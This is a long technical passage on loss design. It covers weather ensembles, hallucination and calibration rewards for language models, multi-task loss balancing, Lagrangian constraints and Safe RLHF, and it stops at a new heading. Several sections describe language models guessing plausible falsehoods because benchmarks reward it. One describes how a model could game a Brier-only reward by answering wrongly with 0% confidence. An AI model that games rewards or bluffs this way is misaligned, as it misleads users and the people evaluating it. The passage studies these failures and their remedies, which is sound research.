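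Google DeepMind's earlier ensemble model, GenCast, starts from random noise and refines it into a map over many steps. Its successor, FGN, trains on CRPS and produces each map in one pass, which makes a 15-day forecast eight times faster. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price et al., 2025) compares the two models on weather from 2023. FGN had a better CRPS on 99.9% of the combinations of variable, altitude and forecast length, by 6.5% on average. For tropical cyclones three to five and a half days ahead, FGN's average predicted track was about as accurate as the one GenCast produced a day later.

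These gains are partly surprising because CRPS scores each place separately. In the four-town example, a model could give each town a 25% risk and earn the best possible CRPS while producing some members with four storms and others with none. FGN seems to avoid this because each member gets its variety from just 32 random numbers. Those numbers influence all 87 million values in the map, so conditions in different places change together. When Alet and colleagues scored averages over whole regions, FGN was 8.7% better than GenCast.

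FGN is also much larger than GenCast. It uses four networks of about 180 million parameters each, while GenCast uses one of 57 million. A smaller version of FGN with only one network still beat GenCast on almost every measure, so size does not explain the whole gain. But the two models differ in both design and loss, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of CRPS.

FGN's long-range humidity maps can still show faint honeycomb artefacts that match the mesh inside the network. These artefacts appear mostly in variables with small weights in the loss. One of FGN's networks also produced unstable forecasts during validation, so the researchers had to retrain it from a different random start.

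### Why language models guess

A language model also has to deal with uncertainty, but most tests grade only its answers. Researchers call a plausible false statement from a model a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. The model gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

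Using a proper score in the first stage of training doesn't prevent this. Language models learn to predict text by minimising log loss, which rewards accurate probabilities. A model with no information about a person's birthday might correctly spread its probability over 365 dates, but it still writes one of them when it generates text. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, developers should expect a model at this stage to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This bound comes from a 2024 theory by Kalai and Vempala. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the theory counts as a "fact" whatever appears in the kind of documents the model learns from, which would include a popular myth.

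Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual grading discourages it. When a right answer earns one point and anything else earns none, even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave a fair answer containing a hallucination.

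Their remedy is to subtract points for errors. A right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −t / (1 − t), where t is a chosen confidence level. A model with a probability c of being right can expect

c − (1 − c) × t / (1 − t) = (c − t) / (1 − t)

points from answering, which is positive only when c is above t. An error costs 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. (The paper gives 2 points for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) This is the same calculation as the hospital's treatment threshold, with a lost point in place of a missed case.

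Kalai and colleagues want test designers to state the confidence threshold t in each question, because the best policy for when to answer depends on the penalty for errors. They also want this change made in established benchmarks, such as the programming test SWE-bench. They think a separate hallucination test would do little while most other tests still favour guessing.

The scheme has limits, several of which the paper acknowledges. It penalises all errors equally, so a wrong birthday counts as much as a wrong drug dose. It is poorly suited to answers such as a biography with one small mistake, and the choice of t is somewhat arbitrary. The argument also rests on theory and a survey of benchmarks, which can't show how much changing the grading would reduce hallucination.

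Another weakness of the score as a training reward is that it works only if the model can tell its good answers from its bad ones. At t = 0.75, a model that is right 40% of the time and can't tell which times loses an average of 1.4 points per answer, so training would teach it to abstain from every question. A model that is 90% confident but right only 60% of the time will keep answering and lose an average of 0.6 points per question.

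### Adding calibration to the reward

Asking the model for a number avoids the choice of t. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues trained a model to give an answer followed by its confidence q that the answer is right. The reward combines correctness with the Brier score:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence earns −0.81, while the same answer with 10% confidence earns −0.01. If the answer's true chance of being right is p, the expected reward simplifies to

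p² − (q − p)²

The best confidence is therefore q = p, and the best answer is the one most likely to be right.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier score alone, a model could earn a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer and reporting 0% confidence. Replacing the Brier score with log loss in the combined reward makes the same strategy worthwhile again. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberate error would earn 0.

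Damani and colleagues tested the reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model. They trained it on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs to create real uncertainty. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error, six other tests |
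|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The calibration reward almost eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. On the other tests, the right-or-wrong reward left calibration worse than in the base model, while the calibration reward nearly halved the error. Most of the benefit came from the reward rather than the extra reasoning about uncertainty. Prompting the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, whereas the model trained with the calibration reward had an error of 0.09 without that analysis.

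However, an error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large, and the model sometimes expressed high confidence in contradictory answers. Nearly four in ten of its HotpotQA answers were wrong, as before, and its confidence scores were only partly useful for identifying them. A right answer had a higher score than a wrong one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

A separate confidence model achieved much of the same improvement on HotpotQA without any change to the reward, but it requires running two large models. With training on mathematics problems instead, both methods had a calibration error of 0.10. A version that first learned from 500 worked examples of uncertainty analysis was better calibrated, but its accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

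### Hallucination rates in autumn 2026

Some published tests now penalise guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the firm Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge, which began with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Its main score adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and ignores abstentions. This is Kalai and colleagues' scheme with t = 0.5.

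The firm also publishes a hallucination rate. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, this is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did not answer correctly. The November figure below accompanied *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the October figures accompanied the firm's article on Gemini 4 Carbon:

| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate | Date |
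|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Maximum | 59% | November 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Maximum | 50% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | High | 11% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | High | 4% | October 2026 |

In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had reported a fall from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. Both figures come from an older set of questions. The firm has since removed the easiest ones, so the later 59% doesn't show that OpenAI's models got worse.

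A model can have a low rate without answering many questions correctly. On the older questions, the lowest rate that Artificial Analysis listed was 1%, for the tiny model MiniCPM5-1B, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. Conversely, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest main score, 67. These figures imply that it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly, or roughly 57% of those it doesn't get right.

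The choice of t can therefore change which model ranks first. Suppose a cautious model answers 60% of the questions correctly and only 2% wrongly. At t = 0.5, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 67 points to the cautious model's 58. At t = 0.75, where each error loses three points, the cautious model leads by 54 to 43.

We can't tell from these rates which rewards a laboratory used. Google might have trained its models with a penalty for errors, but different data or instructions to abstain when unsure could also produce low rates. The rates also depend on the effort setting. Artificial Analysis lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 4% on medium effort and 11% on high. The choice of test can make an even bigger difference. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI changed its own hallucination figure for GPT-6 Astra from 4.2% to 2% on launch day, when Artificial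 Analysis was measuring about 50%.

Laboratories now have some incentive to teach abstention. In the firm's overall ranking of models, accuracy on these questions counts for 10% and avoiding hallucination for 5%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. But the hallucination rate would make a poor training target on its own, because it can rise when a model learns a correct answer. If a model gets 12 questions wrong and declines 9, its rate is 57%. If it then learns the answer to one of the 9, the rate rises to 60%.

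## Adding several losses with weights

The calibration reward adds two terms, correctness and the Brier score, that both run from 0 to 1. Most losses that designers want to combine have no common scale. A driverless car's vision network, for example, may have to label every pixel in an image and also estimate its distance in metres. The usual approach is a weighted sum with fixed weights:

total = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + …

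The gradient of the total loss is w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + …, where g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of the separate losses. Each loss's influence on the parameters therefore depends on both its weight and the length of its gradient.

### Why weights are not priorities

Suppose a model has one parameter, x. The first loss is (x − 1)², which is lowest at 1, and the second is 100(x + 1)², which is lowest at −1. With equal weights, the slope of the total is 2(x − 1) + 200(x + 1), which is zero at x ≈ −0.98. The total is therefore lowest very close to the second loss's minimum, even though the weights are equal. The factor of 100 might mean only that someone recorded the second error in millimetres and the first in centimetres. A weight of 0.01 on the second loss would move the lowest point of the total to 0, halfway between the two separate minima.

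Kendall, Gal and Cipolla (2017) point out in *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics* that the best weights for a network that interprets street scenes depend on whether distances are measured in metres, centimetres or millimetres, and on how noisy each task's data are. Readers therefore cannot infer a designer's priorities from a 50:50 split unless the losses have comparable scales.

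### Physics-informed networks

Engineers meet this problem when they use physics-informed neural networks, which learn to solve the equations that describe heat, waves or fluids. The network takes a position and a time and outputs, say, a temperature. One term of its loss measures how badly the output violates the equation at randomly chosen points. Other terms measure how far the output is from the known values at the edges and at the start. The loss needs both kinds of term because an equation alone usually has many solutions. For example, in a metal rod whose temperature has settled, any straight-line profile satisfies the heat equation, and the temperatures at the two ends determine which line is correct.

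In *Understanding and mitigating gradient pathologies in Physics-informed neural networks*, Wang, Teng and Perdikaris (2020) trained a small network on a two-dimensional wave equation, weighting the loss terms equally. After 40,000 steps the network's error was still 15.7%, because it fitted the boundary poorly. The boundary term's gradients were far smaller than the equation term's.

The imbalance comes from the derivatives in the equation. If the true solution is sin(Cx), differentiating it twice multiplies its size by C², and squaring the error turns that factor into C⁴. With C = 10, the same small error in the wave's height can count 10,000 times as much in the equation term as in the boundary term. Wang and colleagues adjusted the weights during training according to the sizes of the gradients. Together with a new network design, this made predictions 50 to 100 times more accurate across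 a range of problems.

Several papers use variations on this remedy. *Solving Hamiltonian Constraint Equation with Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) divides each term by a running average of its own recent values, so a 10% fall counts about the same in every term. *Stabilized Adaptive Loss and Residual-Based Collocation for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) gives less weight to terms with large gradients and sets a minimum weight so that no term drops out. *Adaptive Hard-Soft Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Robust Boundary-Constrained PDE Solving* (2026) removes the large penalties for fixed boundary values and balances the remaining terms.

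But weights change only the length of each loss's gradient, not its direction. In *Mitigating Gradient Pathology in PINNs through Aligned Constraint*, Luo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that reweighting doesn't fundamentally solve the problem, because the equation and boundary gradients often oppose each other. They instead rewrite the loss terms to reduce the conflict.

### Conflicting gradients

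Two gradients conflict when the angle between them is more than 90 degrees. A small gradient descent step on either loss then raises the other. Suppose a network has two parameters, and the gradients of its two losses are (1, 0) and (−3, 4). Their sum is (−2, 4). With a step size of 0.01, a gradient descent step on the summed loss lowers the second loss by about 0.22 but raises the first by about 0.02.

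Losses can conflict even when nothing has gone wrong. In the one-parameter example, the two slopes have opposite signs at every x between −1 and 1. All these points lie on the Pareto front, where improving one loss always worsens the other.

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, argue that conflict between gradients does harm when the losses also curve sharply and one gradient is so much longer than the other that it dominates the sum. Sharp curvature changes the slopes during the step, so the dominant loss improves less than its gradient predicts and the other loss worsens more.

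### Methods for balancing losses

Researchers have developed many alternatives to fixed weights. Four well-known ones each balance something different.

**Uncertainty weighting**, from Kendall and colleagues, learns the weights along with the model. For two squared-error losses it minimises

L₁ / (2σ₁²) + L₂ / (2σ₂²) + log σ₁ + log σ₂

Each σ estimates the noise in one task's data. A noisy task gets a larger σ and so a smaller weight, while the log terms stop σ from growing without limit. For a given loss L, the best σ² is L, so the method pushes every weighted loss towards one half, whatever its units. It adds one parameter per task. In tests on small street images, a network trained only to estimate depth had an error of 0.640 pixels. Also training it on a second task, with learned weights, cut the error to between 0.53 and 0.54 pixels.

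The method can fail when a loss can get close to zero, because its weight then becomes very large. In the one-parameter example, the total falls without limit as x approaches either 1 or −1, so training would drive one loss to zero and neglect the other. *GradNorm* (Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues, 2017) reports a milder form of this problem in experiments where the weights grew too fast and training soon deteriorated.

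**GradNorm**, their own method, balances the lengths of the gradients and the pace of learning. At each step it adjusts the weights to bring the length of each task's weighted gradient towards

average length × (relative loss remaining)^α

Suppose one task's loss has fallen to 80% of its starting value and another's to 40%. Dividing each by their average, 60%, gives 1.33 and 0.67. With α = 1.5, the slower task's target is 1.54 times the average gradient length, and the faster task's is 0.54 times. With α = 0, both targets equal the average. Chen and colleagues measured gradients only at the last shared layer, which added about 5% to training time.

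**The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA)** looks for a step that improves every loss. Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, adapted it to deep networks. It takes the shortest vector of the form

a × g₁ + (1 − a) × g₂, with a between 0 and 1

If that vector is not zero, a small enough step along it lowers both losses, and when a is strictly between 0 and 1, it lowers them by about the same amount. The basic version needs a separate backward pass (the calculation that produces gradients) for each task, so training with 40 tasks takes roughly 40 times as long. Sener and Koltun derived an approximation that needs only one pass.

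**PCGrad**, from Yu and colleagues, removes the conflicting part of each gradient. When g₁ and g₂ conflict, it replaces g₁ with

g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / |g₂|²) × g₂

and does the same for g₂, then adds the results. Gradients that don't conflict stay as they are. PCGrad does not equalise anything, and *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) points out that its steps do not minimise any clear objective. It also needs every task's gradient for all the shared parameters.

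The last three methods give different steps for the gradients (1, 0) and (−3, 4). The changes in loss are estimates for a step size of 0.01:

| Method | Combined gradient | First loss | Second loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (−2, 4) | +0.020 | −0.220 |
| GradNorm, α = 0 | (0.67, 1.33) | −0.007 | −0.033 |
| MGDA | (0.5, 0.5) | −0.005 | −0.005 |
| PCGrad | (0.64, 4.48) | −0.006 | −0.160 |

All three avoid harming the first loss, but they give up much of the progress on the second. MGDA and PCGrad can also stop early. In the one-parameter example, the two gradients are exactly opposed everywhere between −1 and 1, so both methods stop at the first of these points they reach, and the starting point determines the trade-off. Yu and colleagues proved that PCGrad can stop this way with two tasks, but they expect the randomness of small training batches to prevent it in practice.

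### Tests of plain sums against special optimisers

The papers that introduced these methods all reported better results than a plain sum. In 2022 two groups retested such claims and found that the comparisons had been unfair to the plain sum.

Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, gave every loss a weight of 1 and added standard protections against overfitting, such as dropout. They compared this plain sum with MGDA, PCGrad and several other specialised methods on recognising overlapping digits, predicting 40 attributes of celebrity faces, analysing street scenes and learning up to 50 simulated robot tasks. None of them consistently did better than the plain sum. On the faces, PCGrad took about 35 times as long per epoch as the plain sum. On the 50 robot tasks, training with the plain sum took about 15 hours, while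 PCGrad and MGDA each took more than a week.

Kurin and colleagues suggest that the special methods work partly by preventing overfitting. These methods can stop before the total loss reaches its minimum, much like ending training early. Without the added protections, the plain sum overfitted sooner, which could explain why it looked weaker in earlier papers.

Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, tuned the weights instead of fixing them at 1. For each pair of target languages, they trained 54 models to translate from English, combining nine mixtures of the languages with six learning rates. The best of these models formed a front. MGDA, GradNorm, PCGrad and two other methods all produced models on the training front, but none beyond it. In most runs, the weights these methods chose barely changed during training.

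For French and Romanian, the special methods did worse on new text. Romanian had only 610,000 training examples, against 41 million for French. A mixture of about 30:70 gave the best results for both languages, but the special methods stayed close to equal weights. Computing separate gradients also cut training speed from about 12 steps per second to 5. A plain model four times as deep ran at a similar speed and translated both French and Chinese better.

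Poor tuning can easily make the wrong method look best. Xin and colleagues found that changing which three learning rates a team tries can alter the result six or seven times as much as changing the random seed. On the celebrity faces, published error rates ranged from 8.71% to 9.99% for the plain sum and from 8.25% to 10.82% for MGDA.

The two groups disagree about equal weights. On street scenes, where the segmentation loss was about ten times the depth loss, Kurin and colleagues found that equal weights worked as well as anything else, but Xin and colleagues found that most of the best models were trained with a segmentation weight below 0.2.

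### Why a weighted sum misses dents in the front

Even with tuned weights, a sum can miss some trade-offs. On a graph with one loss on each axis, all the points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. Minimising the total means sliding the line towards the origin until it touches the last achievable point. If the front bulges towards the origin, each point on it can be reached with some choice of weights. But if the front has a dent, the last point touched is always to one side of it, so no choice of weights finds the trade-offs inside the dent.

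Lin, Zhen and colleagues (2019), in *Pareto Multi-Task Learning*, use an example whose simplest version has the losses 1 − e^(−(x − 1)²) and 1 − e^(−(x + 1)²). As before, the first is lowest at x = 1 and the second at x = −1:

| x | First loss | Second loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 1.26 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The compromise at x = 0 is on the Pareto front, because any move away from it raises one of the losses, but no weights select it. If the weights add up to 1, the weighted total at x = 0 is always 0.63, while the total at one of the extremes is always 0.49 or less. With the plain squared losses (x − 1)² and (x + 1)², equal weights would select x = 0. Both pairs of losses rank the values of x identically, so the way a designer measures a loss can determine which compromises a weighted sum can find.

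In their own version of the example, Lin and colleagues tried 100 random weightings and found solutions only at the extremes of the front, while ten runs of MGDA found them only in the middle. Their method divides the graph into regions and searches for one solution in each. Ten runs covered the whole front.

Hu, Xian and colleagues proved in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) that a simple kind of network often has such unreachable points. Its shared layer compresses the inputs into a few numbers, and each task's prediction is a weighted combination of them. The tasks compete when there are fewer of these numbers than tasks. Otherwise, every task can reach its best result at once, and the front shrinks to a single point.

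When the tasks share a single number, they showed that weighted sums can reach the whole front if the signs of some targets can be reversed so that no two tasks' best predictions are negatively correlated. Otherwise, under mild assumptions, weighted sums cannot reach all of it. Two tasks always meet this condition. Three tasks whose best predictions are all negatively correlated do not, because reversing one leaves the other two negatively correlated. The chance that randomly chosen tasks meet the condition falls very quickly as their number grows.

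They then trained a network with one shared number to predict three torques in a robotics dataset. The results of 100,000 random weightings clustered at the corners and edges of the front, where the model does well on only one or two tasks. MGDA found a balanced solution in the middle.

### How both findings can hold

Hu and colleagues say they do not aim to refute Xin and colleagues, and the two results are compatible. Hu and colleagues proved that weighted sums cannot reach some trade-offs in small linear models. Xin and colleagues found that, in much larger networks, the special methods they tried did no better than weighted sums. Their translation models also had only two tasks, and in Hu and colleagues' single-number model, weighted sums can reach every point on the trade-off curve when there are only two tasks. Nobody has shown that this holds for translation networks, and the available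 theory doesn't explain why sums work so well there.

A point in a dent never has the lowest weighted average of the losses, whatever the weights. A benchmark that ranks models by such an average will therefore never put a balanced solution in a dent first, even if users would prefer it.

Randomising between models can also remove a dent. In Lin and colleagues' example, choosing between x = −1 and x = 1 by coin toss gives an average of 0.49 on each loss, lower than the 0.63 at x = 0. Hu and colleagues recommend this as a remedy for weighted sums. Randomising improves the averages, but each prediction still comes from a model that does poorly on one of the tasks.

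### Finding good weights cheaply

The practical objection to tuned sums is the cost of tuning. Yang, Ikemura and colleagues (2025), in *AutoScale*, compared equal weights, the best of 20 sets of weights and ten special methods on three vision datasets. The figures show the average change in error relative to training a separate model for each task, so negative numbers are better:

| Method | NuScenes (driving) | CityScapes (streets) | NYUv2 (rooms) | Seconds per step, NuScenes |
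|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1.14% | 10.62% | 0.97% | 0.453 |
| Best of 20 weightings | −0.44% | −1.42% | −6.73% | 0.453, for each of 20 runs |
| Uncertainty weighting | 0.95% | 5.69% | −3.06% | 0.455 |
| GradNorm | 1.07% | 12.11% | 0.96% | 1.130 |
| MGDA | 5.57% | 22.88% | 0.11% | 1.157 |
| PCGrad | 4.41% | 10.07% | −1.04% | 1.170 |
| FairGrad (a 2024 method) | 0.67% | 0.65% | −6.35% | 1.208 |
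| AutoScale | −0.37% | −0.03% | −5.67% | 0.535 |

Searched weights had the best average on all three datasets, which supports Xin and colleagues, although taking the best of 20 runs makes the searched weights look somewhat better than they are. Equal weights did badly on CityScapes, so Kurin and colleagues' result doesn't hold for every network and set of tasks. One run on NuScenes takes 156 hours, so 20 runs one after another would take 130 days.

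Yang and colleagues found that good fixed weights tend to give the tasks gradients of similar length. Their method, AutoScale, avoids the search by using the first fifth of training to find weights that balance the gradients this way, then keeping them fixed. It came close to the searched weights in one run, though FairGrad did better on NYUv2.

Comparisons of physics-informed networks have also used weak baselines. *PINNeval* (von Bargen, Ebrahimy and Römer, 2026) criticises earlier benchmarks for testing each loss-balancing method in a minimal setup that no longer represents good practice. In one paper it discusses, the reported gains could have come from a new way of choosing points, from the loss balancing used with it or from more precise arithmetic. *PINNeval* proposes testing every method with strong choices for the rest of the training process.

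### Who chooses the trade-off

Even a perfect search for weights requires a definition of "best". Yang and colleagues' average lets a 1% gain on one task cancel a 1% loss on another. On CityScapes, MGDA labelled pixels slightly better than a separate model did, but its error in locating individual objects was 68% higher. Xin and colleagues found that MGDA beat PCGrad and GradNorm when French counted for 90% of the score and Chinese for 10%, but lost to both when the languages counted equally.

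Sener and Koltun point out that if one model is better at the first task and another at the second, nobody can rank them without knowing how much each task matters. Automatic balancing doesn't supply that information. GradNorm, for example, is designed to make all tasks train at a similar pace, which is appropriate only if their importance justifies it.

Lin and colleagues instead offer people a set of models to choose from. For a system that works out a car's position and heading from camera images, three of their models had these errors:

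| Model | Position error | Heading error |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7.3 m | 2.3° |
| B | 7.7 m | 2.2° |
| C | 8.4 m | 1.8° |

Model A locates the car about 1.1 metres more accurately than model C, but its heading is about 0.6 degrees worse, enough to misplace an object 100 metres ahead by a metre. The right choice depends on what the car does with the estimates, so the people responsible for the car should make it. They may find it easier to set a limit on an error than choose a weight. For example, if the heading error has to stay below 2 degrees, only model C qualifies.

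## Constraints in place of penalty weights

A limit on the car's heading error states the result that its designers need. A weight only sets how much position accuracy is worth giving up for a better heading, and the error itself depends on how training turns out. Designers have the same choice whenever they want to hold something down. They can add it to the loss with a penalty coefficient, a fixed weight that asks for less of it, or set a constraint level, which states how much they allow:

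- penalty: minimise f + c × g
- constraint: minimise f, subject to g ≤ ε

Here f is the main loss, g the unwanted quantity, c the penalty coefficient and ε the constraint level.

For the meal company's four deliveries, let f be the mean squared error and g the mean absolute error. As before, a coefficient of 10 gives a quote of 27.5 minutes, which has a mean absolute error of 10.75. If the company wants the mean absolute error to be at most 10 minutes, the best quote is 26. A coefficient of 16 would also give 26, but nobody could guess 16 from the 10-minute limit, and the coefficient needed would change with the next batch of deliveries.

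### How the Lagrangian method works

The Lagrangian method finds the coefficient during training. It replaces c with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which can change but can't be negative, and works with the total

f + λ × (g − ε)

The aim is to minimise this total over the model's parameters while maximising it over λ. If g is above the limit, raising λ increases the total without bound, so parameters that break the limit can't be the minimum. If g is below the limit, the total is largest when λ is zero, which leaves only f. The solution is therefore the set of parameters that gives the lowest f while keeping g within the limit.

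In practice, training alternates between two small updates:

1. λ becomes λ + dual step size × (g − ε), or zero if that is negative.
2. The parameters take an ordinary gradient descent step on f + λ × g.

The second update is the same as training with a penalty coefficient of λ. A fixed penalty is the special case in which the first update never happens.

Suppose the meal company starts from a quote of 30 minutes and a multiplier of zero, with a dual step size of 2 and an ordinary step size of 0.25:

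| Step | Multiplier | Quote (minutes) | Mean absolute error (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 | 12 |
| 1 | 4 | 29.5 | 11.75 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 28.8 | 11.4 |
| 5 | 13.9 | 27.0 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 16.2 | 26.0 | 10.0 |

The multiplier grows while the error is over the limit, and more slowly as the excess shrinks. It slightly overshoots, the error dips just below 10 minutes, and the multiplier then settles at 16. This final value is also the rate at which the mean squared error would fall if the limit were loosened, so allowing another 0.1 minutes of absolute error would lower the mean squared error by about 1.6.

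### A problem that no fixed weight solves

In the meal example, a fixed coefficient could have given the same answer as the limit. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties, gives a problem where no fixed coefficient can do this. The task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, with sin x at most 0.5. Over this range cos x falls and sin x rises, so the answer is the largest x that the limit allows, which is π/6, or about 0.524.

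With a penalty, the task becomes minimising cos x + c × sin x. That curve bulges upwards for every coefficient, so its lowest point is always at one end of the range:

| Coefficient c | Total at x = 0 | Total at x = π/6 | Total at x = π/2 | Lowest at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.12 | 0.5 | π/2 |
| 0.577 | 1 | 1.15 | 0.577 | π/2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.37 | 1 | both ends |
| 2 | 1 | 1.87 | 2 | 0 |

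Suppose we want to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below 0.5. The solution is x = π/6, but minimising a weighted sum of cos x and sin x can't find it, because the trade-off curve is non-convex there. The minimum is always at an endpoint. At π/2, sin x is 1, twice the limit. At 0, sin x is 0, which meets the limit, but cos x is at its maximum. The correct Lagrange multiplier is 0.577, but if we use that value as a fixed weight on sin x, the weighted sum is highest at π/6.

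Letting the multiplier change isn't enough here either. Gradient descent moves away from a peak, and Ramirez and colleagues found that the plain updates either oscillated around π/6 or got stuck at one end. They needed to damp the updates with a proportional-integral (PI) controller. A plain multiplier is a running total of past violations, and the controller adds a term proportional to the current violation, so the pressure on x rises as soon as it crosses the limit and eases as soon as it comes back. With enough damping, the method found the right answer for every limit they tested, from 0.1 to 0.8.

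A fixed coefficient can work if it applies only to the excess over the limit, as in cos x + c × max(0, sin x − 0.5). For any c above about 1.73, the minimum is at exactly x = π/6. Ramirez and colleagues exempt such penalties from their criticism.

### The cost of searching for a weight

Even when a suitable coefficient exists, finding it can take many training runs. Ramirez and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and wanted no more than about 50% of its weights to stay active, as a company might to fit a model on a phone. They put a penalty on the active share and searched for the coefficient by bisection, which repeatedly tries a value between one that is too low and one that is too high:

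| Run | Penalty coefficient | Weights active |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% |
| 3 | 0.032 | 68.1% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% |

The seventh run came within the paper's tolerance of one percentage point. The paper cites earlier work in which a constrained method solved the same problem in a single run, and in its own timings a constrained run took only 1.6% longer than a penalised one. The penalty's disadvantage here was the number of runs needed to find a suitable weight. Training accuracy was at least 99.96% in all seven runs, so overshooting the target did little visible harm.

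Their other experiment used 400 points, split evenly between two classes. A simple classifier had to give the first class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried the same 20 numbers, from 0 to 100, first as penalty coefficients and then as dual step sizes. No coefficient brought the average within one percentage point of 70%. A coefficient of 1 gave 54%, and the next one, 2.15, gave 75% with an accuracy of 74%. Fifteen of the 20 step sizes reached the target, with an accuracy of 84%.

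The multiplier settled at 1.83. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a finer search might have found a penalty coefficient that worked, but a step size only has to be roughly right, because it affects how fast training approaches the limit and doesn't change the limit. They still recommend penalties for mild preferences, where any exact limit would be arbitrary.

### A limit on unfair errors

Suppose a hospital's pneumonia model misses 12% of sick patients in group A and 5% in group B, and the hospital will accept a gap of at most 2 percentage points. Because the gap could go either way, the hospital needs two limits, each with its own multiplier:

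- miss rate A − miss rate B ≤ 0.02
- miss rate B − miss rate A ≤ 0.02

The model exceeds the first limit by 0.05. With a dual step size of 1, the first multiplier rises by 0.05 at each update until the gap starts to narrow, while the second stays at zero. Miss rates have no useful gradient, so designers can update the multipliers with the real rates and the model with a surrogate, such as the average log loss on each group's sick patients.

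Under this limit, the model can lower its loss by missing more patients in group B, because the first multiplier adds λ × (miss rate A − miss rate B) to the loss. A model that misses 12% of patients in each group meets the limit with a gap of zero. A hospital can rule this out by limiting each group's miss rate separately, for example to 6%.

Ramirez and colleagues also think constraints improve accountability. A team using a fixed penalty can accept a wider gap by lowering the coefficient, which looks like routine tuning. If it had to raise a stated limit from 2 points to 4, an auditor could see the change and ask why.

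### Safe RLHF: helpfulness under a harm limit

Language-model developers have to balance helpfulness against harm, because a model that refuses every request is harmless but useless. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the rewards come from a reward model trained on people's choices between answers. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) had annotators rank answers separately for helpfulness and harm, and mark each answer as safe or unsafe. Annotators agreed more often on these separate questions (69% for helpfulness and 67% for safety) than on a single overall preference (62%).

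The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harm judgements. The cost model is meant to give harmful answers positive scores and safe answers negative ones. The language model is then trained to maximise average helpfulness while keeping the average cost below a limit. A multiplier on the cost rises whenever the average is above that limit.

Three rounds of this training, starting from the open model Alpaca-7B, cut the share of harmful answers on the evaluation prompts from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also found the final model more helpful. The constraint explains only part of these gains, because researchers also added new attack prompts before the second and third rounds. A more direct test compared the multiplier with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low weights improved one goal but worsened the other.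 Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the multiplier, as judged by GPT-4.

### Limits that hold only on average

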